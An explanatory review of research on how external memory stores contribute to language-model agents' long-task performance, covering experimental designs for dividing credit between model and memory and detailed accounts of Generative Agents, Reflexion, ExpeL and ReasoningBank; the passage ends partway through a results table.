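# External memory as the source of long-horizon competence in language-model agents

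## What external memory is and how its contribution can be measured

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues the text it is given. An agent is a conventional program that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running a command, opening a page or moving a game character, and returns the results to the model as new input. External memory, or the store, is text, code or files that the agent keeps outside the model so that later calls can read them. Since 2023, developers have attached stores to agents that play games, hold long conversations and write software.

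Nobody has settled how much of language-model agents' success on long tasks comes from external memory and how much from the model that writes to and reads from it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks, including 397 on memory and context management, and listed separating the model's contribution from that of the software around it as an open measurement problem.

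### A model call and the loop around it

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. While an agent works, the weights of its base model (the trained model inside it) stay fixed, so each call starts from the same weights and whatever text the program sends. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for developers building on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning the program must send the whole conversation with each request. A developer can even write the model's earlier "replies" by hand. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers keep the conversation for a short time, but it is still stored outside the model.

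The context window limits how much text one call can involve, including the reply. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for most of the company's current models. That is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's tutorial *parametric memory and context*. An agent can still run out of room, because every file it opens and every command output adds text. Accuracy also falls as the text grows, an effect known as context rot, so leaving things out may help even when everything would fit.

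All the software around the base model (prompts, tools, control loop, memory) is called the scaffold or harness. At each step the harness assembles the input, the model replies with an action, and the harness executes it and records what happened. The model therefore retains nothing from one step to the next except what the harness puts back into its context, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*.

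A store adds two operations to this loop. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for them that simplifies to three lines, where s is the task, h is the recent history of actions and results, and M is the store.

1. Retrieve: m = Retrieve(M, s, h). The scaffold picks out the part of the store that seems relevant.
2. Act: a ~ π(a | s, h, m). The model π chooses an action a, given the task, the recent history and the retrieved text. The sign ~ means that the choice is partly random.
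3. Update: M ← Update(M, h). The scaffold, or the model itself, writes something about what happened back into the store.

One of their test tasks shows why the third line matters. An agent buys a camera body in one session (a stretch of work with one continuous context) and a lens in another. The right lens depends on which body it bought. The first session's history h is gone once that session closes, so in the second session the agent can find out which body it bought only through m. He and colleagues run the update at the end of each session, while other agents write notes as they go. The notation also covers the simplest store, in which Update appends the full transcript and Retrieve returns all of it.

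There is a proof that a fixed model with an external memory can run any program, so theory sets no limit on what such a system can compute. The proof does not establish what a particular model will do with a particular memory.

### Where the past can survive

An agent can keep state in the transcript inside its context window. This record is the most faithful but the shortest-lived, because it disappears when the session ends or the scaffold trims it to make room.

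External memory can also be kept in a store written deliberately for later calls to read. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, lets the model create, read, edit and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions.

The environment is the third place where information about a task can persist, and the easiest to overlook. A code repository with a half-finished feature records most of what the agent has done, and so does a saved game. If a coding agent's notes are deleted, the next session can still read the code, run the tests and work out roughly where things stand, so removing the notes measures only what they add to the repository. Deleting notes in a conversation removes far more, because the environment stores nothing. Two experiments that both "remove memory" may therefore differ greatly in how much information they take from the agent.

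The borders between these places are partly a design choice. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) make this point about the line between agent and environment in general in *Externalization in LLM Agents*. A progress file saved in the repository, for example, belongs to both the store and the environment. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, also count the weights as a kind of internal memory. When the weights are fixed, whatever they contain counts as part of the model's contribution.

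### Facts the task requires and getting better at the task

Long-horizon competence is the ability to finish tasks that need many dependent steps or several sessions. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing it with long context or long-term memory. A long horizon is a property of the task, a long context is a property of the model, and long-term memory is a property of the whole system. Each can occur without the others. For example, a scaffold that summarises aggressively can let a model with a small context window complete a long task, while a model with an enormous window has no long-term memory if every session starts without information from earlier ones.

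One way memory can raise an agent's score is by supplying a fact that the task requires, such as the camera body in the shopping example. Without that fact, even a perfect reasoner would have to guess. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) uses 48 artificial histories whose answers are random codes, so that no model could have learned them in training and guessing scores practically zero. Every point therefore depends on some record of the history. This makes the test good for comparing memory stores, but the size of the gain doesn't show whether the agent has become more capable.

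The other way is to store something, such as a warning about a repeated mistake or a piece of code that worked last time, that makes the agent better at tasks it could already attempt. Here the score without memory is a meaningful baseline, and a rise above it is evidence of added competence. The two approaches overlap in practice. Zhou and colleagues, following the psychologist Donald Norman, point out that a shopping list turns a hard recall problem into an easy recognition problem without changing the shopper's memory. A good checklist does the same for an agent, whether its contents are classed as facts or as skill.

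The choice of tasks matters for the same reason. He and colleagues excluded questions from their search tasks that an agent could answer in a single interaction, because those place no demand on long-term memory. This makes sense for a test of memory systems, but the remaining tasks cannot show how often ordinary work needs external memory.

### Four experiments for dividing the credit

An ablation removes one component and measures the change. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) does this with a small scaffold in which three mechanisms can be switched on or off one at a time, while the model, instructions, tools, stopping rules and budget stay fixed. In any ablation, it is worth checking what "off" means. With context management off in *MedicalHarness*, the agent keeps its accumulated history without summaries, so the test compares summaries with raw history rather than history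 with no history. Removing memory does not always hurt performance. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) compared four forms of memory with none across 17 tasks and several models, and memory improved performance in 149 of 204 comparisons, lowered it in 45 and tied in 10.

A transplant gives one agent or model a store written by another. Goyal and Ray compare model B reading A's store with B reading a store it wrote itself. The reader is the same, so the difference comes from the writer and shows what B loses by inheriting another model's notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) instead freezes the store, disables writing, and compares each reader with its own score without memory, which shows whether the inherited notes are worth having at all. A transplant can show a loss on the first comparison and still show a gain on the second. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents gained from other models'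 memories but gained most from their own.

A model swap keeps the scaffold and changes the base model. If the new model starts with an empty store and fills it, the swap changes both the model that writes to the store and the model that reads from it. Only a swap with an inherited, frozen store changes the reading model alone. The result also applies only to the scaffold tested. Zhang and colleagues cite scores on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, where six leading models under one standard scaffold lay within 4.9 percentage points of each other. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to another scaffold raised its score from 45.9% to 55.4%. Those two scaffolds differ in much besides memory, so the 9.5-point gain is an effect of all their differences combined.

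A crossed design runs every combination of model and memory. This makes it possible to measure their interaction, meaning how much the effect of memory depends on the model that uses it. The drawback is that each new factor multiplies the number of runs. Few experiments cross models with memory alone. Wang and colleagues crossed them with whole scaffolds, running five models under five scaffolds, three times each, on 107 medical tasks, for a total of 8,025 runs.

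### A two-by-two example

Suppose a weak and a strong model attempt the same tasks with and without a store. The numbers are invented.

| | Without memory | With memory | Gain from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Strong model | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Gain from the stronger model | 30 points | 50 points | |

Memory adds 10 points to one model and 30 to the other. The difference, 20 points, is the interaction.

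The best cell scores 60 points higher than the worst, and how much of that gain is credited to memory depends on the order of the changes. If memory comes first, it adds 10 points and the model upgrade adds 50. If the model upgrade comes first, each adds 30. Averaging over the two orders gives memory 20 points and the model 40. This averaging rule is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory.

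So memory's share of the gain is a sixth, a half or a third, depending on the order. Analysis of variance, the method Wang and colleagues use, gives another answer, though the arithmetic is correct in every case. The four cells average 45, and their squared distances from that average sum to 2,100, of which the model accounts for 1,600, memory for 400 and the interaction for 100. Memory's share is then 19%, or 24% if the interaction is included.

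Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, proved that fixed credits for each part can add up to the value of every combination of parts only if the parts do not interact. In the table, memory alone is worth 10 and the stronger model alone 30, but together they are worth 60, so no formula can give memory a single credit that works for every combination. Ben-Gal and Tong were studying teams of models that share one reward, but their proof uses only the value of each combination, so it also applies here. The geneticist Lewontin (1974), in *Annotation*, had made the same point about genes and environments by comparing them to two men building together. Each man's contribution can be counted if both lay bricks, but not if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks.

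The shares also depend on which models are in the table. If a model almost as good as the strong one replaced the weak one, the model's share would fall sharply, even with the same store. This is probably one reason published figures disagree. Zhang and colleagues argue that, among leading models of similar strength, scaffolds often matter as much as models or more. Wang and colleagues compare five open-weight models of quite different sizes and attribute about a quarter of the variance to the scaffold and its interaction with the model. The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Memory multiplies the weak model's success by 1.5 and the strong model's by 1.6, so the interaction nearly disappears when measured in ratios.

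A Shapley value can still be a useful summary if the tasks are long enough to need memory. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports results for all 32 combinations of five agent components around a small model. Memory's average contribution was −0.016 on trivia questions that need several facts, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and +0.015 on school arithmetic problems. Both kinds of task are too short to need notes, so the figures have little bearing on long-horizon work.

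### The model's hand in its own store

The label "with memory" doesn't show who wrote the memory. In most agents the model writes it, so the strong model reaches 80% by reading its own notes, and those 30 points are partly the result of its own earlier work.

Transplanting notes from one model to another can separate the writer's contribution from the reader's. Suppose the strong model scores 65% with the weak model's notes (again an invented figure). Then 15 of its 30 points remain when the weak model writes the notes, and the other 15 depend on a better writer. The balance differs between systems. In *ContextFact* (2026), a test of recall from long conversations, changing the reader moved accuracy by 6.8 to 8.1 points, while changing the writer moved it by 0.7 to 1.9.

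In a game or a software project, the stronger agent also gets further, so it has better experiences to write down. Its store may be richer even if its note-taking is no better. Goyal and Ray avoid this problem by having both models summarise the same fixed history.

### Baselines that a fair test needs

A gain over a comparison agent means little unless we know what resources that agent had. At least five comparisons are worth running, and each rules out a different alternative explanation for the gain.

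- The same agent with no memory. This rules out the possibility that the model would have finished the task anyway.
- The same agent with irrelevant text of equal length in place of the retrieved memory. Extra text can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains, and a longer input can lower accuracy. Only a gain over this baseline belongs to the content.
- A full-history baseline, which shows the model the whole past record and uses no memory system. It rules out a victory won by starving the rival of information. Where the record fits in the context window, this is often the comparison that matters most.
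- Plain retrieval, which searches the unedited record and shows the model the best-matching passages. If it does as well as an elaborate store, then search did the work, and the summarising and linking added nothing.
- Equal extra attempts. Agents that learn from failure usually get several tries. With a 30% chance per independent try and a reliable signal of success, three tries succeed 66% of the time with no memory whatsoever.

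The last item also covers money and computing time. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) lists extra guidance, extra spending on model calls and opportunities for repair among the things that can change success on their own. Writing to a store and consulting it also use model calls, so Wang and colleagues count the calls that produce summaries against the agent's budget.

Even with all five baselines, a gain can be hard to interpret, because memory changes what the agent does and therefore what it finds out. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) replays recorded interactions to separate the effect of seeing retrieved advice from the effect of the interactions that the advice produces. In one condition, the agent sees the advice but works from interactions collected without it. In the other, it works from interactions collected with the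 advice but doesn't see the advice itself. In several cases, either the advice or the interactions alone led to worse results than no memory, while the two together led to better results.

The measurement setup also needs testing. Before their main runs, Goyal and Ray checked that scores fell when they removed the memory, recovered when they supplied the correct evidence, and declined as they corrupted the store. These checks revealed four bugs in their code.

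## Generative Agents: a memory stream with reflections

Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 characters in a simulated small town called Smallville and let a language model run their lives for two days of game time. Each character is a separate agent with its own store, and all of them use the same base model, gpt-3.5-turbo, an early version of ChatGPT. A character starts as one paragraph about a job, a family and some neighbours, which the scaffold splits into phrases and files as the first memories. (Verbs such as "invite" and "know" are shorthand here for what the program makes a character do or write, as they are in the paper.)

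The design has lasted. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most memory systems that rely on retrieval still use its scoring rule.

### The memory stream and the retrieval score

Each agent's memory store is a long list called the memory stream. Each entry holds about a sentence of plain English, along with when it was created and when it was last retrieved. Most entries are observations, such as that the refrigerator is empty or that Maria is studying for a chemistry test. The same list also holds reflections and plans. People can read all of it, which is one reason some philosophers consider such agents safer than other kinds.

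The full memory stream did not fit in the model's context window, and Park and colleagues expected it to distract the model even if it had fit. Summarising all the memories worked poorly in the one example they give. When the café worker Isabella was asked what she was passionate about, the model used the summary to give a vague answer about collaborations and cleanliness. When it was given selected memories instead, she talked about planning events and making people feel welcome.

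So the scaffold scores every memory against the current situation:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

- Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the last retrieval.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the model assigns when the scaffold creates the entry. The prompt offers brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as a 10. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush on a date got an 8.
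- Relevance is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. One embedding stands for the memory and the other for the query.

The scaffold then rescales each component so that the lowest value in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights (the α's) to 1. The scaffold adds memories to the prompt, highest score first, until the context window is full.

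Recency decays slowly, taking about 138 hours to fall by half. A memory that goes unretrieved for the whole two-day simulation still keeps 79% of its starting value. But rescaling stretches these small differences, so the least recently retrieved memory always gets 0 for recency and the most recently retrieved gets 1.

This example retrieval uses invented numbers. Someone asks Maria what she would give Wolfgang for his birthday, and her store holds four memories. The last four columns give the rescaled components and their sum.

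| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Importance (1–10) | Similarity | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria invites Klaus to the party | 10 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.17 |
| Maria passes Wolfgang in the hall | 3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.76 |
| Wolfgang describes his mathematical music | 30 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| Maria eats breakfast | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

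If the prompt has room for two memories, it includes the party and the hallway. The only useful memory ranks third because it is old, so it is left out.

### How reflections form

The scaffold adds up the importance ratings of recent events and triggers a reflection when the total passes 150. The agents reflected two or three times a day.

To produce a reflection, the model first reads the 100 most recent memories and proposes three high-level questions they could answer, such as what Klaus is passionate about. The scaffold uses each question as a search query and gathers matching memories, including earlier reflections. The model then draws five insights from these numbered memories and cites its evidence. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". The scaffold stores each insight as a new memory, with pointers to the memories it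 cites. Since reflections can cite other reflections, they form trees with observations at the bottom.

In *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents*, Feng, Feng and Qin (2023) describe both steps as kinds of summarising. They call the questions an extremely short summary of recent events and the insights a summary with citations. Their paper is a commentary without an experiment, but it suggests that "reflection" can be read simply as text that condenses what the store already holds.

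The scoring rule favors condensed text. Suppose Maria's agent wrote the reflection "Wolfgang is interested in mathematical music" four hours ago, with importance 7 and similarity 0.80. The reflection now ranks first, with a score of 2.52. The search that produced it also retrieved Wolfgang's original remark, which reset that memory's recency and moved it from third place to second, with 2.23. Reflection can therefore help even if the model infers nothing new, because it makes old facts rank higher.

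### Plans and changes of plan

Without plans, the model chose actions that made sense individually but not as a full day. Klaus, for example, ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. To prevent this, the scaffold gives the model a summary of the character and of the previous day and prompts it to write a rough agenda of five to eight items. The model breaks these into hour-long blocks and then into actions of 5 to 15 minutes, each with a place, a start time and a duration. It fills in the fine detail only for the near future, because plans change.

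At every time step, the scaffold records what the character perceives and retrieves what the character knows about the person or thing in view. It then asks the model whether the character should continue with its plan or react. If the character should react, the model rewrites the plan from that moment on.

### The interviews and their ratings

Park and colleagues tested the agents by interviewing them at the end of the two days. They wrote 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory ("Who is running for mayor?"), plans, reactions ("Your breakfast is burning!") and reflections, such as whom the character would like to spend time with and why.

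Four versions of each agent answered the questions: one with the full memory stream, one without access to reflections, one without access to reflections or plans, and one without access to anything in the stream. Crowdworkers, one for each character, also wrote answers in the character's voice after watching a replay of its life and reading its memory stream. The first author checked one answer from each worker for basic quality, and new workers redid the answers for four of the 25 characters.

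The judges were 100 English-speaking adults in the United States, recruited online. Each watched a replay of one randomly chosen character and had access to its memories. They saw one question from each category and ranked the five answers to each from most to least believable. The team converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system built for ranking video-game players.

| Condition | Rating | Uncertainty (σ) |
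|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 29.89 | 0.72 |
| No reflections | 26.88 | 0.69 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 | 0.68 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 | 0.70 |

A Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether ranks differ between groups, showed a clear overall difference (H(4) = 150.29, p < 0.001). Pairwise Dunn tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, gave p < 0.001 for every pair of groups except the two ranked lowest.

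Park and colleagues also report that the best version beat the worst by 8.16 standard deviations. These standard deviations measure TrueSkill's uncertainty about each rating, which shrinks as more judges take part, not how much people's judgments vary. A win rate is more informative. If the team used TrueSkill's default settings, the ratings imply that the full version would beat the version without memory about 93% of the time and the version without reflections about 70% of the time.

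### How much of this is memory?

About half of the gap between the best and worst versions, 4.43 of 8.68 points, comes from access to observations. Much of that is due to missing information, since a character without a record of the past two days cannot know who is running for mayor, however good the model is. Plans add 1.24 points and reflections add 3.01, but these shares hold only for the order in which the team removed the parts. The experiment covers four of the eight possible combinations of the three kinds of memory, and none of the four has reflections without plans.

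The reflection result is more interesting, because the version without reflections could still search the observations behind them. Without reflections, Maria said she didn't know what Wolfgang liked, despite many conversations with him, but with them she suggested books or software for mathematical music. This is decent evidence that condensed notes improve answers more than retrieving observations and plans alone, at least with this model and this scoring rule.

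Judges ranked answers by how believable they were, so the rankings are not evidence about finishing long tasks. Believability is a loose measure even of knowledge. The crowdworkers had read the memory stream, yet their answers ranked below those of a model that had only observations, and the difference between them and the model with no memory was not statistically significant. Effort and style probably affected the rankings a good deal.

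The weaker versions were never run in Smallville. All four versions answered from memory stores that the full version had filled, since separate simulations would have drifted apart and made comparison difficult. Park and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative, because an agent without reflections would have behaved differently, and presumably less coherently, during the simulation. That is plausible, but they did not test it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that removing reflection made behaviour repetitive and context-free within 48 simulated hours, but no such simulation took place. The survey also argues that having memory often matters more than the choice of model, which an experiment with a single model cannot support.

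### News, a party and some bad memories

The simulation is closer to a long task. At the start, only Sam knew he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. Two days later, 8 of the 25 characters knew about Sam and 13 knew about the party. The team traced what each character knew to a conversation in its memory stream, so none of them had guessed. The share of pairs who knew each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to 222 of the 300 possible pairs. Of 453 answers about knowing other characters, 6 were false.

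Isabella invited guests, gathered materials and got help decorating the café. Five of the twelve invited characters came. Of the seven who did not, three said they had a conflicting commitment. The other four said they were interested but never put the party in their plans, even though the invitation was stored in their memory.

The simulation had no comparison run without memory. Agents could hardly spread an invitation without storing it somewhere, so memory was surely necessary here, but one run cannot show how much reflections or plans contributed. The run cost thousands of dollars and took several days.

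Some errors were retrieval failures. Rajiv had heard about Sam's candidacy but said he hadn't been following the election closely. Tom remembered he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but was unsure whether there was a party. As characters learned about more places, they also made odder choices, and several began going to the bar for lunch.

Other errors came from the model. Isabella made up an announcement by Sam. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the economist the model knew from training. The model's trained politeness also affected the memory stream. Isabella accepted nearly every suggestion for her party, including a Shakespeare reading. These suggestions became part of her remembered character, and she later claimed an interest in English literature.

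### Later tests of reflection

A direct test would give one agent the raw records and another only the reflections. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) defines both conditions for software agents. Other experiments address the question less directly.

*Lyfe Agents* (Zhao, Naim and colleagues, 2023) used a task with a right answer. A police officer in a virtual town had to identify a murderer by talking to other characters, some of whom misled him. With nine agents, he named the right suspect more than 60% of the time after 15 minutes. The team then removed either a running summary of events relevant to the agent's goal or the mechanism that condenses memories and deletes near-duplicates. Each removal sharply lowered success, although the agents kept the same model and a searchable database of memories. This suggests that condensing memories helps, but the running summary also keeps the goal in view,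 so it does more than a Smallville reflection.

*APT* (2024) switched memory and reflection on and off separately in a building agent running on GPT-4o. Memory raised scores by 47.3% on average, while reflection without memory raised them by 12.8%. Since this kind of reflection works without memory, it must be a different mechanism from reflection in Smallville, where agents store their reflections as memories.

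The clearest evidence on newer models comes from a follow-up by the same first author. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each, had models predict their answers to a social survey, and scored the predictions by agreement with the real person. The prompt contains the whole interview, so there is no retrieval. The original GPT-4o prompts also included reflections that the model wrote from the viewpoint of different social sciences. The team dropped the reflections when moving to Claude Opus 5.5 because they made no difference to performance. They may have done little for GPT-4o either, which scored 66% without them and 67% with them on 50 participants, though the two runs used different releases of the model. Reflections probably matter less when the model can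 read the full record.

The follow-up also varies both the model and the information it receives, which the Smallville experiment did not. These are the accuracies on the survey:

| | Basic demographics | Full interview | Gain from the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 65.6% | 9.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.4% | 69.4% | 9.0 points |
| Gain from the newer model | 4.2 points | 3.9 points | |

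The interview helps both models about equally, and it helps more than twice as much as switching to the newer model. The two models' prompts also differed, so the gain from switching is approximate. In a separate comparison with a fixed prompt, the best newer OpenAI model was 5.0 points more accurate than GPT-4o. However, neither model wrote the record it read, and predicting a survey answer takes a single step, so errors can't accumulate as they would over a long task.

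## Reflexion: stored self-critiques

The reflections in Smallville summarised whatever a character had recently seen. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) used written notes more narrowly, to help an agent retry a task it had failed. After a failed attempt, a model writes a critique, the scaffold stores it, and the next attempt at the same task starts with the critique in the prompt. They called this verbal reinforcement because past failures change the agent's behaviour through text.

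### Attempt, score, critique, retry

The agent has three parts. The actor is a language model that takes the actions or writes the answer. The evaluator scores the result. It can be another model, a hand-written rule, a set of software tests or a comparison with the correct answer. The self-reflection model is a language model that explains failures. It can be the same model as the actor with a different prompt.

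1. The actor attempts the task. The record of its actions and their results, called the trajectory, serves as short-term memory.
2. The evaluator scores the trajectory, often with a bare pass or fail. A pass ends the loop.
3. After a fail, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier critiques, and writes a new critique.
4. The scaffold adds the critique to the store, resets the task and returns to step 1.

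The store usually holds one to three critiques, and once it is full, each new critique replaces the oldest. The actor sees all of them, so it doesn't need to search the store. Each task starts with an empty store.

### A mug and a desk lamp

ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text. The agent types commands such as "open drawer 6" and reads what happens. In one task it has to examine a mug with a desk lamp.

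On the first attempt, the agent opens several drawers and then reaches desk 1, which holds a mug and a lamp. It picks up the mug, then looks for a lamp and walks to desk 2, which has none. It tries twice to use a lamp there, but nothing happens and the attempt fails.

In the critique, the model blames its failure on looking for the mug before the lamp. That diagnosis is doubtful, since the agent had both objects in front of it and walked away. But the model also records that the lamp is on desk 1 and plans to go there first. On the second attempt, the agent does this and finishes in three actions.

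The room is the same after every reset, so the lamp's location is a fact the task requires, like the camera body in the shopping example. Shinn and colleagues describe two main ways memory helps in ALFWorld. The agent can spot an early mistake in a long attempt, and it can search a room thoroughly over several attempts. What it learns from searching one room is of little use in a different room.

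### The main results

In ALFWorld, the agent ran on GPT-3 and attempted 134 tasks. A simple rule marked an attempt as failed if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or if it took more than 30 actions. With critiques, the agent completed 130 tasks over 12 rounds of retries. A comparison agent that retried under the same rule without critiques stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished about 22 percentage points behind.

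HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The scaffold compared each answer with the correct one and showed the agent whether it was right. Shinn and colleagues tested three models on 100 questions, in one setup where the agent searched for the articles itself and another where it was given the relevant text.

| | Searching, without critiques | Searching, with critiques | Text supplied, without critiques | Text supplied, with critiques |
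|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 30% | 55% | 60% | 77% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 26% | 38% | 57% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 39% | 51% | 68% | 80% |

The best-known result comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems. The agent judged its code with up to six tests it wrote itself and kept a single critique. GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set of problems, it fell from 80.1% to 77.1%, apparently because the agent's own tests were less reliable there. Solutions that passed them were still wrong about 16% of the time, compared with about 1% on HumanEval. The agent stops once a solution passes its tests, so it never writes a critique of a wrong solution that passes.

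Shinn and colleagues stopped testing Reflexion on WebShop, a simulated online shop, after four rounds because the agent was not improving and its critiques were not useful. They concluded that the method struggles with tasks that require a lot of exploration.

### The last attempt or a critique of it

The most informative experiment on memory is an ablation on HotpotQA in which the agents were given the source text. One agent retried with nothing stored. A second saw its most recent attempt in full. A third saw its most recent attempt and also wrote a critique of it before retrying, and it scored 8 points higher than the second.

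All of these agents could retry and all received the success signal, so neither retrying nor the signal can explain the difference. The last attempt also contains everything the critique was based on. The 8-point difference is therefore evidence that writing out what went wrong helps the model beyond seeing the raw record, which fits the Smallville result. The evidence is weak, because the difference is only eight questions out of 100 and the critique required an extra model call that the second agent didn't make.

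A second ablation used GPT-4 on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust, switching the tests and the critiques on and off separately.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Without tests | 60% | 52% |
| With tests | 60% | 68% |

Tests alone don't change the score, critiques alone lower it by 8 points, and the two together raise it by 8. Without tests, the agent can't tell when its code is already right, so it keeps editing and breaks it. The interaction between them is 16 points, larger than the total gain, so it makes little sense to assign the stored critique a value of its own. The sample is again small, as 8 points is four problems.

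The gain disappeared with StarChat-beta, a small, weaker open model, which solved 26% of HumanEval with or without Reflexion, averaged over eight runs. Shinn and colleagues concluded that useful self-correction emerges only in stronger models. But changing the model changed every part of the agent, so the weak model may have written bad tests, written bad critiques or failed to use good ones. Among the three stronger models on HotpotQA, the gain doesn't grow with ability, and the oldest, text-davinci-003, gained the most.

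### Extra attempts and a success signal

A Reflexion agent gets several attempts and some indication of whether each one worked. The comparison agents in ALFWorld and HotpotQA could also retry, but the headline HumanEval result compares an agent that can revise its code with a model that writes it once.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, tested how well simple retrying works. Their "retry" baseline asks the model for new code up to five times, stopping when the code passes the problem's example tests. "Warming" does the same but makes the model's output more random on later tries. Neither stores anything between tries. The team ran each agent five times with an April 2024 version of GPT-4, then repeated the comparison with a June 2023 version. Costs are for one run through all 164 problems.

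| | Accuracy, 2024 model | Cost | Accuracy, 2023 model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 | 86.5% | $2.94 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 | 80.2% | $8.29 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 | 88.8% | $3.95 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 | 90.6% | $3.88 |

Reflexion cost more than retrying and scored lower than both retrying and a single attempt. This is strong evidence against using it on HumanEval but weaker evidence about stored critiques, because the baselines use tests supplied with the problem to decide when to stop, while Reflexion relies on tests the model wrote. Better tests could account for much of the difference. Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether reflection helps with code generation, and suggest that it might on harder problems.

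The success signal matters just as much. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed that Reflexion's HotpotQA loop uses the correct answer to decide when to stop. With that signal, two rounds of self-correction raised GPT-4's accuracy from 49% to 59%. Without it, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer, and accuracy stayed at 49% after one round and fell to 43% after the second. On school arithmetic problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89%. The models often couldn't tell whether their reasoning was right, and they sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

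An earlier version of the paper also shows how much the correctness signal can improve accuracy without any critique. GPT-4 got 82% of a set of five-option questions right. An agent that knows which answers are wrong and guesses among the remaining options fixes a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, which raises accuracy to 91%. Self-correction with the same signal reached only 85.5%. For GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues report that guessing came close to self-correction, at 87.9% against 89.7%.

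Guessing can't explain the HotpotQA gains in the same way, because those questions have no list of options. Shinn and colleagues also report that agents without critiques never fixed a failed HotpotQA question by retrying, even though the model's output varied between tries. The critiques probably helped, but only with an answer key to show when the agent was wrong.

All of these experiments used models that are several generations old. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction works with reliable external feedback and that large-scale fine-tuning can teach it to a model. Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, and these models often check and revise their work as they reason. A single call can therefore do some of the work for which Reflexion needed a loop. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025)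 found that adding self-correction methods to such reasoning models improved them little and took a lot of time. Later work on stored lessons has focused on carrying them from one task to the next.

### Lessons carried from task to task

In *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an agent uses Reflexion to practise on training tasks, and a model then extracts general lessons for new ones. The model compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, looks for patterns across successes, and adds, edits, upvotes and downvotes lessons in a list. On a new task, the agent sees the whole list and the most similar successful attempts from practice. It gets one try, so extra attempts at the test task can't explain its score.

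In the HotpotQA experiment, the model answering the questions was always gpt-3.5-turbo, but the model writing the lessons varied. The agent scored 28% without memory, 32% with lessons by gpt-3.5-turbo and 39% with lessons by GPT-4. Retrieved examples alone gave 31%, so gpt-3.5-turbo's lessons added almost nothing. Most of the benefit came from giving a weaker model stored lessons written by a stronger one. When Zhao and colleagues also fed Reflexion's critiques into the lesson-writing step, the score dropped to 29%, possibly because some critiques contained invented details.

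They also ran something close to the irrelevant-text baseline. In ALFWorld, the agent scored 40% without memory, 42.5% with random successes from practice as examples, and 59% with examples similar to the current task, so the content of the examples clearly mattered.

ExpeL still needs a practice phase with a success signal. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) needs neither. After each task in a stream, a model judges whether the agent's attempt succeeded, without access to the correct answer. It then writes several lessons, from failures as well as successes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. The scaffold adds these lessons to the store and searches it for relevant ones when the next task arrives.

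The test used WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, and allowed one attempt per task. The middle column shows results for Synapse, a rival method that reuses past trajectories.

| | No memory | Past trajectories | Written lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
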